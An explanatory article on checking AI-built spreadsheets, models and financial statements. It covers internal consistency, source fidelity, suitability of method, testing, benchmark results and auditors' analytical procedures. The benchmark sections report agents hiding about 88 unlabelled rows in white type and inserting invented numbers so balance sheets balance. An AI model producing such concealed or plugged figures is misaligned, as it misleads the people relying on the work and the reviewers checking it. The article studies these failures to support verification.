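# Verifying AI-generated charts, models and financial statements

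## What it takes for a chart, model or financial statement to be correct

An analytical output is a chart, a spreadsheet model, a statistical model or a set of financial statements that someone makes to support a judgement or a decision. For example, a bank reads a borrower's financial statements before it lends, and a builder uses a spreadsheet to work out a bid. AI systems can now produce any of these outputs from a written request. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a spreadsheet program to carry out a task over many steps, can produce a complete workbook without the user seeing any of those steps.

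A correct chart, model or financial statement meets three requirements, and an output can meet any two of them and still fail the third. The first is internal consistency, which means that the figures and formulas agree with one another. The second is source fidelity, which means that the figures match the documents or data behind them, including unit, period and definition. The third is suitability of method, which means that the calculation, with its assumptions, answers the question asked.

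### One chart, three ways to be wrong

For example, a retailer's ledger, its record of transactions, might show sales this year of $120,000 in the north, $80,000 in the south and $50,000 in the east. The correct total would be $250,000.

Suppose a chart shows three regions with bars at 120, 80 and 50, but its caption gives the total as 240. Someone typed the total when the eastern region's figure was 40 and didn't update it when the figure changed to 50. The bars match the ledger, and adding up the regions is the right way to get a total, so the chart fails only on internal consistency. A reader can find this error by adding up the bars, without seeing the ledger.

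If the eastern bar instead showed 45, which was last year's figure, and the total showed 245, the chart would still be internally consistent and its method would still be fine. But it would fail on source fidelity, and only someone who checked the period in the ledger would notice.

In the last case, the chart again has the correct bars and the total of 250, this time next to last year's total of 230. It shows growth of 8.7%. But the owner had asked whether the shops were selling more goods than a year ago, and prices have risen by 10% since then. Sales of 250 at this year's prices come to about 227 at last year's, so the shops sold slightly fewer goods. Although every number on the chart matches the ledger, the method is unsuitable because it compares money when the question was about goods.

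Detecting each of these errors takes different evidence: the chart alone, the ledger, or the owner's question. An older pair of terms from spreadsheet research partly matches these distinctions. *A Paradigm for Spreadsheet Engineering Methodologies* (Grossman and Özlük, 2008) separates verification, which means checking whether the spreadsheet correctly implements the intended model, from validation, which means checking whether that model adequately depicts reality. It describes a poor model with flawless formulas as "verified and invalid". The scheme has no separate category for an input copied from the wrong year, but that error is common enough, and the check for it different enough, to deserve one.

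### Inputs, formulas and displayed values

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Some cells hold values that a person or program entered, and the ones a calculation starts from are its inputs. Other cells hold formulas, which compute results from the contents of other cells, and those results can feed further formulas. The program normally displays only a formula's result, so a typed 240 looks the same as a computed 240 until the user selects the cell or switches on a view that shows all formulas.

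An experiment with an AI tool shows how much this can matter. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, asked Excel AI, a customised version of ChatGPT running on the now dated GPT-4o, to price a garden-variety building job. A wall is to be 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick $2, and the bid adds 30% to the expected cost. For lava rock the calculation runs:

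- volume: 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 cubic feet
- labour: 2 × 8 × 3 × $10 × 1.2 = $576
- material: 240 × $3 = $720
- cost: $576 + $720 = $1,296
- bid: $1,296 × 1.3 = $1,684.80

The tool's first file contained all the right numbers but no formulas, although the prompt had asked for them. After a follow-up request, the tool produced a second file with eleven inputs in separate cells and eight formulas that computed the same results. The two files display the same bids but behave differently when an input changes. If the wall grows to 25 feet and the labour stays the same, the second file shows a volume of 300 cubic feet and a lava-rock bid of $1,918.80. In the first file, changing the volume to 300 leaves the bid at $1,684.80 because the bid is hardcoded, meaning that it is a fixed value typed where a formula should be.

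The problem predates AI. *Computational Models of Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes spreadsheets as programs that hide the flow of data behind "static" values, which makes them hard for later maintainers to understand. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty when eight people worked with an AI agent in Excel, using test software that highlighted the cells that changed at each step. Four of them said that they still couldn't see the logic, and that clicking through the cells one by one was impractical over a large range. The group was small, but there is little reason to doubt the complaint, because it follows directly from how spreadsheet programs display cells.

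A chart plots values from cells, and formulas may calculate those values. A reader who receives only the picture can't see the cells or the formulas.

### Running a spreadsheet and running other software

Users can judge much other software by its results, without reading the code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the example of a program that creates customer accounts. The tester enters a new person's details and checks that an account now exists with those details in it. Sabouri and colleagues distinguish a running application, which is separate from the code that produced it, from a spreadsheet, in which the computation and the finished product are the same object. A faulty spreadsheet usually displays a wrong number that looks like any other, and seldom crashes or fails visibly.

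This contrast is easy to overstate, because a spreadsheet is also a program. According to Grossman and Özlük (2010), the model in any spreadsheet could be written as algebraic equations or coded in a conventional programming language. Large financial planning models are often full applications, and *Spreadsheets Grow Up* compares three professional methods for building and debugging them. This suggests that one could check a spreadsheet by running it, as with other programs.

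*When, why and how to test spreadsheets* (2008) argues for testing a spreadsheet by entering known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It calls this the only way to tell what a spreadsheet actually does. A reviewer who reads the formulas, however thoroughly, can offer only an opinion that they will behave correctly. A successful test is more objective, even if it covers only some of the paths through the calculation.

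That seems right, but it assumes that somebody has the expected results. Panko discusses this as the oracle problem, where an oracle is any way of knowing that a result is correct. The new customer account has an obvious oracle. A five-year cash forecast for a product that nobody has sold before usually has none, since a manager who already had the right answer wouldn't need the model. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on what US financial-reporting law means for spreadsheets, also notes that many spreadsheets perform calculations that nobody has done before, and that finding correct outputs for test cases may be prohibitively hard. Panko considers writing down the mathematics first and using that as the oracle. He finds the idea promising but unproven, because people make mistakes in the mathematics too, and the only practical way to compute it may be another spreadsheet.

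Some tests are useful despite this objection. After changing a working spreadsheet, its owner can re-enter the old inputs and compare the new results with the old ones, which programmers call regression testing. Both Panko and *Sarbanes-Oxley* recommend it. It needs no outside answer because the earlier version serves as the oracle, but it misses any error that was already in that version. A modeller can also work a small case by hand. Setting all the inputs to 0 or to 1 exposes certain errors, though Grossman and colleagues point out that such trivial tests cannot establish accuracy.

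A calculation is hard to test when nobody knows the right answer yet, so the distinction between spreadsheets and software is probably the wrong one to draw. A Python program that forecasts the same five years of cash has the same oracle problem as the workbook, and a spreadsheet that computes income tax is easy to test if the tax authority publishes worked examples. Business spreadsheets often calculate answers that nobody knows yet, and their display makes testing harder by hiding the formulas.

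### The problem of confidence

Grossman and colleagues give a name to the position of someone who receives a spreadsheet from a colleague, a student or an AI tool and has to decide whether to rely on it. They call it the "problem of confidence". Their starting point is a list of five requirements that a spreadsheet must meet before anyone can sensibly reuse it with new inputs:

1. Each input value sits in a single cell.
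2. Cell formulas do all the calculations.
3. No calculation contains a hardcoded number.
4. Input cells and formula cells have appropriate labels.
5. The calculations are accurate.

Checking everything on this list except accuracy is nearly mechanical. A person with minimal training can switch on Excel's formula view and see whether the inputs have their own cells, whether formulas do the calculations, whether those formulas contain stray numbers and whether the labels make sense, though this is tedious in a workbook with thousands of formulas. To check accuracy, the recipient can test the spreadsheet, but usually lacks the right answers to test against. The recipient can also read the formulas, but this takes skill and still lets errors through. Grossman and colleagues needed only a minute or two to judge the accuracy of their own trial models because the models were tiny and they already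 had correct versions, advantages that a person with a real business question lacks.

In one of their trials, the tool got the daily costs right but the total wrong. The prompt described a man who bought apples every day for a month and asked for his total spending based on the price and the number he bought each day, but supplied no figures. The tool filled thirty rows with made-up prices and quantities, and typed in each day's cost as a plain number. In an unlabelled column next to these costs, it added formulas that multiplied each cost by the number of apples a second time. The cell for total spending added up that column and displayed more than $1,350, while the daily costs add up to about $160. Switching to the formula view reveals all of this in seconds.

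The formula view would not expose a misunderstanding of the request. The builder asked the tool to add a profit margin of 30% to the expected cost of the wall, so it was right to multiply $1,296 by 1.3. But many people in business use "margin" to mean profit as a share of the price, which would make the bid $1,296 ÷ 0.7, or about $1,851. If the builder had asked only for a bid "with a 30% margin", the same workbook, with every input in its cell and every label in place, might have been $167 too low.

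The list also doesn't require the inputs to match a source, although it does require accurate calculations. The invented apple prices sat in single, labelled cells. This omission isn't a flaw in a list about reusability, but anyone who treats the list as a full test of correctness will miss the need to check inputs against their source.

The tool in these trials is now old, so its error rates are no guide to current systems. The problem of confidence depends much less on the tool. A better tool makes fewer errors, but its user still cannot tell from the displayed values which workbooks contain them.

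### Three financial statements that fit together

The figures in a company's financial statements depend on one another more tightly than those in most spreadsheets, which gives a checker more relationships to check. There are three main statements. The income statement lists revenue and expenses over a period and ends with net income, the profit. The balance sheet shows what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what is left for its owners (equity) on a single date. The cash flow statement explains how cash changed over the period.

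An invented company will show how they connect. All figures are in thousands of dollars, and the company pays its costs, interest and tax in cash during the year. It begins the year with cash of 100, receivables (money that customers owe) of 50 and equipment of 200, so its assets total 350. It has debt of 150, share capital of 120 that its owners put in, and retained earnings (past profits it has kept) of 80, so its debt and equity also total 350.

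During the year, the company earns revenue of 400 and has costs of 300. It charges depreciation of 20, the part of the equipment's value used up that year.

| Income statement | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 |
| Costs | −300 |
| Depreciation | −20 |
| Interest | −10 |
| Tax | −20 |
| **Net income** | **50** |

Net income differs from cash flow. Depreciation reduced the profit by 20 although no money left the company, so the cash flow statement adds it back. Receivables rose by 15 because customers have yet to pay for that much of the revenue, so the statement subtracts the 15. The company also bought equipment for 40, repaid 20 of its debt and paid its owners a dividend of 10.

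| Cash flow statement | |
|---|---|
| Net income | 50 |
| Add back depreciation | +20 |
| Increase in receivables | −15 |
| *Cash from operations* | *55* |
| Equipment bought | −40 |
| Debt repaid | −20 |
| Dividends paid | −10 |
| **Change in cash** | **−15** |
| Opening cash | 100 |
| **Closing cash** | **85** |

The closing balance sheet follows line by line from the opening one.

| Balance sheet | Opening | Change in the year | Closing |
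|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 | −15 | 85 |
| Receivables | 50 | +15 | 65 |
| Equipment | 200 | +40 bought, −20 depreciation | 220 |
| **Total assets** | **350** | **+20** | **370** |
| Debt | 150 | −20 repaid | 130 |
| Share capital | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Retained earnings | 80 | +50 net income, −10 dividends | 120 |
| **Total debt and equity** | **350** | **+20** | **370** |

An accounting identity is a relation that must hold in any complete and correct set of financial statements. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), a collection of test cases for AI systems that check financial statements, uses several of them. Assets equal liabilities plus equity (here, 370 = 130 + 240). Net income on the income statement (50) equals the figure at the top of the cash flow statement. Closing cash on the cash flow statement (85) equals cash on the balance sheet. Each opening balance equals the previous year's closing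 balance, unless the company has restated its accounts.

Identities of this kind test internal consistency, but they can't show whether the figures match their source. If all the figures were in euros but labelled as dollars, every identity would still hold, because multiplying all the figures by one exchange rate keeps both sides of each equation equal.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A check can miss a real error or flag something correct. The detection rate, which research papers usually call recall, is the share of real errors that a check finds. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags.

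Panda's list of error types includes net income that differs from the change in retained earnings. In the invented company, net income is 50 but retained earnings rose by 40 because the company paid a dividend of 10. A checker that applied this rule literally would report an error even though the statements are correct. Panda also gives the fuller relation, which subtracts dividends and purchases of the company's own shares from net income before comparing it with the change in retained earnings.

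The detection rate and the false positive rate mean little without each other, and a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Of the 1,985 sets of statements in Panda's collection, which come from 43 large US companies, 43 are correct (one per company) and 1,942 contain an error inserted on purpose. A checker that reports an error every time, without reading anything, is right in 97.8% of these cases. Its detection rate is 100%, but so is its false positive rate, because it flags all 43 correct sets.

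Ordinary work has the opposite mix, with many correct items and few wrong ones, so even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Panko estimates that developers leave errors uncorrected in 2% to 5% of all formulas. If a workbook has 1,000 formulas and 20 are wrong, the low end of that range, a checker with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would find 16 of the errors and also flag 49 of the 980 correct formulas. About three in four of the 65 alarms would be false, and 4 errors would remain undetected.

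## The errors AI systems make in analytical work

Few people have time to check every cell of a workbook that an AI agent built, so it helps to know which errors are common. In 2026, several groups studied this by grading agents on sets of professional finance tasks, called benchmarks. The results become outdated quickly because AI companies replace their language models every few months, so a score means little without the date and the name of the model.

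### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

A fair assessment of AI errors compares them with those of people, who make many mistakes in spreadsheets. Panko estimates that developers leave errors in 2% to 5% of all formulas. If a workbook has 100 separately written formulas, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 5% per formula, that chance falls below 1%. Real errors cluster, and many do little damage, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a large workbook that nobody has reviewed probably contains an error, even if a person built it.

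*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 25 tasks. Each task requires building a complete financial model of a real company, for example to price a takeover or decide on a loan. On ten of the tasks, finance experts graded the work of a human expert, of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
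| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Workbooks easier to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

With only ten tasks, the gap between the human experts and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human expert on three tasks, and a single poor result, for the company Rackspace, accounts for nearly half the total difference. The gap between the human experts and Opus 4.6 is harder to attribute to chance.

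The people linked their formulas correctly but were weaker on judgement. Some made crude forecasts, for instance by keeping an item at a flat percentage of sales or averaging a few recent years despite a visible trend.

### Fixed values, wrong references and files that disagree

The two AI agents had more basic problems. Krumdick and colleagues found them good at extracting information from documents and explaining their reasoning, but poor at building the workbook. Both often hardcoded values instead of using formulas.

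Both agents also pointed formulas at the wrong cells. Some formulas combined unrelated quantities, and some forecasts drew on the wrong period. Such errors can be hard to spot from the result. If a company expects its customers to owe it 15% of each year's revenue, and revenue grows from 400 to 440, receivables should be 66. A formula that refers to the earlier year gives 60, which looks just as reasonable.

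Instead of using Excel's data table, a built-in feature that recalculates a result for a range of inputs, one agent imitated it with about 88 hidden, unlabelled rows in white type. The agents also often inserted an invented number to make a balance sheet balance. Krumdick and colleagues describe these errors, which helps a checker recognise them, but don't count how often they occur.

A smaller commercial test also found problems with formulas. For *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), published on 28 April, the consulting firm Ankura gave identical prompts to Claude for Excel, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT in Excel and the free and paid versions of a tool called Shortcut. Each tool built three models for a fictional retailer with revenue of about $180 million: a long-range plan, a 13-week cash forecast and an analysis of customer profitability. The tools took 7 to 10 minutes. Ankura judged none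 of the models ready for use. It reports that every tool either got fundamental formula mechanics wrong or left the structure incomplete or inconsistent, though it also calls the models "structurally complete", which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Each tool had one attempt at each model, with no follow-up requests, and Ankura expects that further prompting would have improved the results. Ankura does not identify the versions of the language models behind the tools.

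Outputs that consist of several files can also contradict each other. A slide might show a valuation that the attached workbook doesn't produce, and a checker who opened only the workbook would miss it. Lau, Dücker and colleagues identified such contradictions as a major obstacle in *BankerToolBench* (April 2026). Their 100 tasks come from investment banking, and many require a spreadsheet together with slides or a memo. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine language models they tested, met 57% of the criteria for technical correctness and 66% of those for internal consistency, which cover whether names, numbers and formulas match across files and sheets. Bankers rated none of the AI outputs as ready to send.

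### How MBABench-2.0 works

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models and investigated the cause of each failure. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, appeared in October.

Other benchmarks show less about the causes of errors. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) includes debugging tasks in which an agent must find and repair errors without being told their location or type. But as Poeltl and colleagues point out, its grading mostly compares cell values with a reference, which can establish that a value is wrong but not why. In GDPval (2025), which covers 44 occupations, experts choose between pairs of outputs, which doesn't identify the errors in them.

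Finance experts wrote the 101 tasks in MBABench-2.0, which range from personal-finance calculators to company valuations. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The agent receives a workbook with instructions, inputs and questions, and has to build the model from scratch and record its answers. It also receives a set of house standards, like the guidelines a firm might give its staff.

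Poeltl and colleagues tested over 20 agents. Each combined one of eight language models with its vendor's web application, a coding tool, an Excel add-in or a program that the researchers wrote.

They graded the workbooks on 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task and 36 only where relevant. One criterion requires every answer to be correct, so a single wrong, missing or hardcoded answer violates it. The others cover matters such as constants inside formulas, clear row labels and whether a user can move the timeline by changing one date. Fixed rules decide 20 of the criteria, and an AI judge decides the other 109.

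To pass, a workbook must have every answer right. Among the other criteria, it may violate at most one of the most important, two at the next level of importance, three at the level below that, and two of the least important.

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents with weaker language models or products passed none. Agents did better when only their answers counted. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and on 45% of the hard ones. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks. Most agents also did well on standard calculations such as bond pricing, financial ratios and comparisons of actual results with a budget, even in hard tasks. On harder tasks, more of the answers were wrong, but the workbooks were still complete and tidy.

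In *DayMonthYear*, one of the harder tasks, an agent can easily value a company as of the wrong date. The agent has to build linked financial statements for each of 3,653 days, value the company and answer 130 questions. Valuing the company means converting its future cash into what it is worth on a chosen date. Excel's function for this would return the value on 31 December 2026, but the task requires the value on 20 July 2027, so the agent must add 201 days of growth. At an illustrative discount rate of 10%, an agent that forgets this step reports a value that looks plausible but is about 5% too low.

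Only Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Claude Cowork application, answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook still failed the benchmark's pass rule. The workbook had fixed dates and a fixed ten-year horizon, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially.

### Five causes of wrong answers

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt that contained a wrong, missing or hardcoded answer and identified five main causes.

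| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit figure with a budget that used a narrower definition |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Building the model but leaving every answer cell blank |
| Implementation errors | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
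| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The salary error arose when the instructions called for a bi-weekly payment schedule. If an employee earns $6,000 a month, the faulty model shows a charge of $12,000. The salary in the input cell is right and the formulas add up, so a checker has to compare the workbook with the instructions. A misreading in *DayMonthYear* is similar. One question was about the cash flow from share capital and other money paid in by shareholders during a period, which was 26.4 million, but seven agents reported the total balance, 933.6 million. Both figures appear in the same model, so a checker has to compare the answer with the question.

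Judgement errors are harder to identify because the instructions don't rule them out. In the profit example, the agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget that left it out. Suppose gross profit is 390 before adding other operating income of 30, and the budget is 400. The agent compares 420 with 400 and reports a surplus of 20, when there is a shortfall of 10. An accountant would put both figures on the same basis without being told. Other agents used only a company's cash to repay its debt, although it still had an unused credit line.

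Delivery failures are much easier to find. Apart from the blank answer cells, some files displayed the error #NAME? after a program recalculated them, meaning Excel didn't recognise something in a formula. Anyone who opens and recalculates the file will see the error.

An implementation error occurs when the instructions were clear but the agent built the model incorrectly. One agent booked a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, so a payment of 50 would leave cash 100 too high. The loan error was a missing final payment, which a checker could find by counting the periods.

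The customer share above 100% made the estimated market about 50 times too large. Sense checks would catch an absurd result like this, but they would be unlikely to catch the errors in the salary or the profit comparison, since neither result is impossible. That may be why so few failures fall under this heading.

### Why the strongest agents still misread instructions

The mix of causes depends on the strength of the agent. For the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT, misreading and poor judgement account for 85% of the failed attempts, and implementation and delivery errors for 13%. For the eight agents that used Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen, the shares are 52% and 47%. (The Gemini version was 3.8 Flash.)

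Poeltl and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make far fewer errors in building and delivering the workbook, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. Misreading and judgement errors can therefore make up a larger share of failures without becoming more frequent. Of 100 failures by weaker agents, 52 come from misreading or judgement, 47 from building or delivery and 1 from a missing sense check. If stronger agents cut the 47 to 8 and the other numbers stay the same, they fail 61 times, and misreading or judgement accounts for 85% of those failures.

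Building errors likely shrink while misreadings persist because an agent can find many building errors by itself, although the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. The agent can recalculate the file, notice a blank cell or an error message, and fix the problem. After a misreading, it builds a working model of the wrong thing, and the checks it writes into the workbook start from the same misunderstanding.

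The instructions may have caused some of the errors. When seven agents give the same wrong answer, the wording of the question is an obvious possible cause. The experts repeatedly revised the instructions to remove ambiguities, and one agent got all 130 answers right, but that doesn't rule this out. People often write vaguer requests in everyday work, so misreadings may well be more common there.

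Fixed values in place of formulas seem to have become less of a problem since the April tests, at least among the leading agents. In MBABench-2.0, most agents used live formulas and kept their assumptions in one place. But Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both running in Codex, often hardcoded the numbers in their summary sheets. Better language models may not fully explain the improvement, because Poeltl and colleagues gave their agents written standards and often a full commercial product, while Krumdick and colleagues deliberately used a minimal set-up.

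A checker reviewing work from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 should probably start by comparing the request with the workbook's assumptions, to see whether each figure has the right definition, what it includes, which period it covers and when each payment falls. With a weaker system, it makes sense to recalculate the file first and look for blanks, error messages and payments with the wrong sign. This is quick, and nearly half of such systems' failures in MBABench-2.0 were building or delivery errors. The checker still needs to read the request, because weaker systems misread instructions too.

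### How much the scores can tell

The pass rule in MBABench-2.0 is strict about answers. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each question right would answer all 130 questions in *DayMonthYear* correctly only 27% of the time. Real errors tend to come in groups, because one misreading can spoil many answers, so the actual chance of a perfect score would be higher. A strict rule also seems reasonable for work where one wrong number can change a decision. The rule is lenient on the other criteria, and the AI judge misses some violations, so Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

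They also publish a more lenient score, the weighted share of criteria that a workbook meets. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, averaged 90.1 out of 100 at its highest effort setting. An unchanged input workbook would generally score around 50, so 90.1 is further from finished work than it sounds.

Scores for the same language model differ even more from one benchmark to another. GPT-6 Astra has a 16% pass rate in MBABench-2.0 but an accuracy of 71.7% on the undated leaderboard of Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*. It scores 22.9% on GDP.xlsx, a test of reasoning over existing workbooks, according to the undated page of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The tasks and grading rules differ, so none of these scores measures the share of its spreadsheets that a user can trust.

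Each agent in MBABench-2.0 made one recorded attempt per task. If the 101 tasks were a random sample, a 16% pass rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 24%. A single attempt also doesn't show whether the agent would pass the same tasks again. In BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues ran each agent three times. By coincidence, GPT-5.4 also passed 16% of those tasks, under a different rule, but only 13% when all three runs had to pass.

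There is no human baseline either. Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, and that a reliable figure would take several qualified people per task. Those reasons are fair, but without a baseline nobody can tell whether 16% is worse than an unaided professional would do. Given Panko's error rates, many human first drafts would probably fail too. The human experts in FrontierFinance did better than the agents, but they were compared with older systems and averaged only 77.2%.

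A language model's results also depend on the product it runs in. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate differed greatly between Codex and ChatGPT, as did Claude Fable 5.1's between Claude Code and Claude for Excel. Accuracy varied much less across the commercial products. In Excel, Fable 5.1 gave nearly as many right answers as in Claude Code but explained fewer of its formulas, which makes the workbook harder to review. The web applications and add-ins don't display a version number, so Poeltl and colleagues recorded the date of every attempt. Vendors can change these products without renaming them, so a published pass rate may describe an older version.

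## What it shows when an output looks plausible

On the harder tasks in MBABench-2.0, AI agents got more answers wrong but still delivered complete and tidy workbooks. People who receive such a workbook often judge it only by whether it looks plausible. That judgment may be either an impression, which a neat layout, a fluent explanation or figures with two decimal places can create, or a sense check, in which the reader works out a range for the result before looking at it.

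Suppose an AI agent forecasts next year's room revenue for an 80-room hotel. The hotel can sell 80 × 365 = 29,200 room-nights a year. It charges $120 a night on average, and in past years it has sold between 60% and 80% of its room-nights. Revenue should therefore be between about $2.10 million and $2.80 million. A forecast of $3,104,712 fails the check, because the hotel would have to sell about 89% of its room-nights.

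A reader who sees the forecast first may well accept it. The exact figure suggests a careful calculation, and since 89% isn't impossible, it is easy to think of reasons why next year will be busy. *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) reports a bias of this kind among auditors. Some formed an expectation after seeing the client's unaudited balance, and others formed one without seeing it. Those who saw it favoured explanations and information suggesting that the balance was reasonable. This is a good reason to write the range down before opening the file.

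### How much a passed check should change one's belief

Two pass rates determine how much a passed check is worth: the share of wrong outputs that pass and the share of right outputs that pass. Let *p* be the chance of an error before the check, *w* the pass rate of wrong outputs and *r* the pass rate of right outputs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

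chance of an error after a pass = (*p* × *w*) ÷ (*p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

The detection rate is 1 − *w*, and the false positive rate is 1 − *r*.

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A quick look passes 80% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones, while a sense check passes 10% of the wrong ones and 98% of the right ones.

| | Quick look | Sense check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that pass | 320 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
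| Right outputs that pass | 570 of 600 | 588 of 600 |
| Chance of an error after a pass | 320 ÷ 890 = 36% | 40 ÷ 628 = 6% |
| Chance of an error after a fail | 80 ÷ 110 = 73% | 360 ÷ 372 = 97% |

When an output looks plausible, the chance that it contains an error falls only from 40% to 36%, but when it looks implausible, the chance rises to 73%. It therefore makes sense to act on a bad impression but give little weight to a good one.

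The value of a pass depends on the ratio *w* ÷ *r*. If 95% of the wrong outputs looked right too, the ratio would be 1 and the chance of an error would still be 40% after a pass. AI output may be close to this case, because AI agents produce neat layouts even on tasks they get wrong. In human work, neatness is at least a weak sign of accuracy, since a person who takes care over the layout may also take care over the formulas.

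The remaining chance of error also depends on *p*, the chance of error before the check. The most accurate agent that Poeltl and colleagues tested got at least one answer wrong on 55% of the hard tasks. If *p* is 55%, the same hypothetical sense check leaves about an 11% chance of error instead of 6%.

A second look by a colleague adds less than the formula predicts. Applying the formula twice would bring the 40% down to 32% only if the two looks were independent, and an error that looked right to the first reader will probably look right to the second.

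### Persuasive captions and AI explanations

A polished, fluent output does harm when people trust it more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment can detect this only if it measures both trust and accuracy, as *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) does. In one scenario, participants see a chart from a financial adviser who calls an investment "one of the best investments", although it ranks near the middle of the full dataset. They rate how trustworthy the chart is and estimate the investment's rank on a scale from 0 to 100. A participant who rates the chart as highly trustworthy and puts the investment at 90 has trusted it too much, even if every value in the chart is correct.

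Sabouri and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that an AI system's explanations can either help or mislead readers. A study by He and colleagues found that plausible-sounding but flawed plans easily misled users. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied on AI less often when its explanations made an answer easier to verify. People tended to accept an answer when checking it took more effort than seemed worthwhile.

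In the hotel example, an agent might say it assumed 89% occupancy "because demand is growing". That sounds reasonable but gives the reader nothing to check. If it said the 89% came from July and August bookings, the reader could see that the figure leaves out the quiet months.

Sabouri and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who tested interfaces that made users think before accepting an AI system's suggestion. These interfaces reduced overreliance, but users preferred less demanding systems, with which they performed worse. A user's satisfaction with an AI tool is therefore poor evidence that its outputs are right.

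Sabouri and colleagues built an agent called PISTA that pauses after each important step and shows the formula and the data range behind it. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a conventional agent. With PISTA, they caught errors that the researchers say a review of the finished workbook would have missed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an explanation is most useful when it comes with the formula and data it describes.

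### Errors that fall inside the range

A sense check can't find an error smaller than the uncertainty in the expected range. One example is the mistake in *DayMonthYear* of valuing the company on 31 December instead of 201 days later, on 20 July.

Suppose the company will generate $8 million of cash in the first year, growing by 2% a year for ever. At a discount rate of 10%, its value on 31 December is $8 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = $100 million. Over the next 201 days, the value grows by a factor of 1.10^(201/365), or about 1.054, so the correct value on 20 July is about $105.4 million. A model that omits this adjustment gives $100 million.

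Someone checking this figure would have to allow for error in the discount rate, which is an estimate. At 9.5% the correct value on 20 July would be about $112 million, and at 10.5% it would be about $99 million. The wrong figure of $100 million falls inside that range, even though half a percentage point is a modest allowance. A more careful sense check would therefore hardly help. To find the error, the checker has to compare the date in the request with the date the formula uses.

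Two large errors can also pass if they offset each other. Suppose the hotel should expect to sell 70% of its 29,200 room-nights at $120. The correct revenue forecast is 29,200 × 0.70 × $120 = $2,452,800. An agent mistakenly uses the summer occupancy of 84% and a price of $100, which is what remains after a booking website's commission. Its forecast is 29,200 × 0.84 × $100, which is also $2,452,800.

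The revenue is exactly right, but the errors affect other results. If cleaning costs $25 for each night a room is occupied, the correct cost is $511,000 and the model's is $613,200, so the forecast profit is $102,200 too low. Checking total revenue against an expected range can't reveal this. Checking occupancy can, because the model's 84% is above the 60% to 80% of past years.

Errors can cancel out over time too. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of a cost of $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. Dividing the annual cost by twelve gives $3,041.67 for every month, when January should have $3,100 and February $2,800. The annual total is correct, so checking it doesn't reveal the monthly errors, but a company that needs its cash balance at the end of January gets the wrong figure.

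### How auditors turn plausibility into a test

Auditors, who examine companies' financial statements, use a stricter form of sense check called a substantive analytical procedure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, described it in *AU Section 329 Substantive Analytical Procedures*, an older version of its current standard. The procedure has three parts:

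1. The auditor forms an expectation of the amount from relationships that should hold, such as the one between wages and the number of employees.
2. The auditor decides how large a difference is acceptable without further investigation.
3. The auditor compares the recorded amount with the expectation and investigates any larger difference.

For example, an auditor might check the hotel's revenue for the past year. Housekeeping records show 20,440 occupied room-nights, and the price list and booking records give an average price of $120, so the auditor expects revenue of $2,452,800. If the accounts show $2,580,000, the difference is $127,200. This is above the $50,000 threshold, so the auditor has to investigate.

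The manager might say that a conference in May allowed the hotel to charge more. Under the older PCAOB standard, auditors should ordinarily corroborate such an answer with other evidence. If the conference invoices explain only $60,000, the remaining difference of $67,200 is still above the threshold, so the auditor has to test the revenue in another way. Corroboration is easy to leave out of an informal sense check, where a reader may accept the first plausible explanation.

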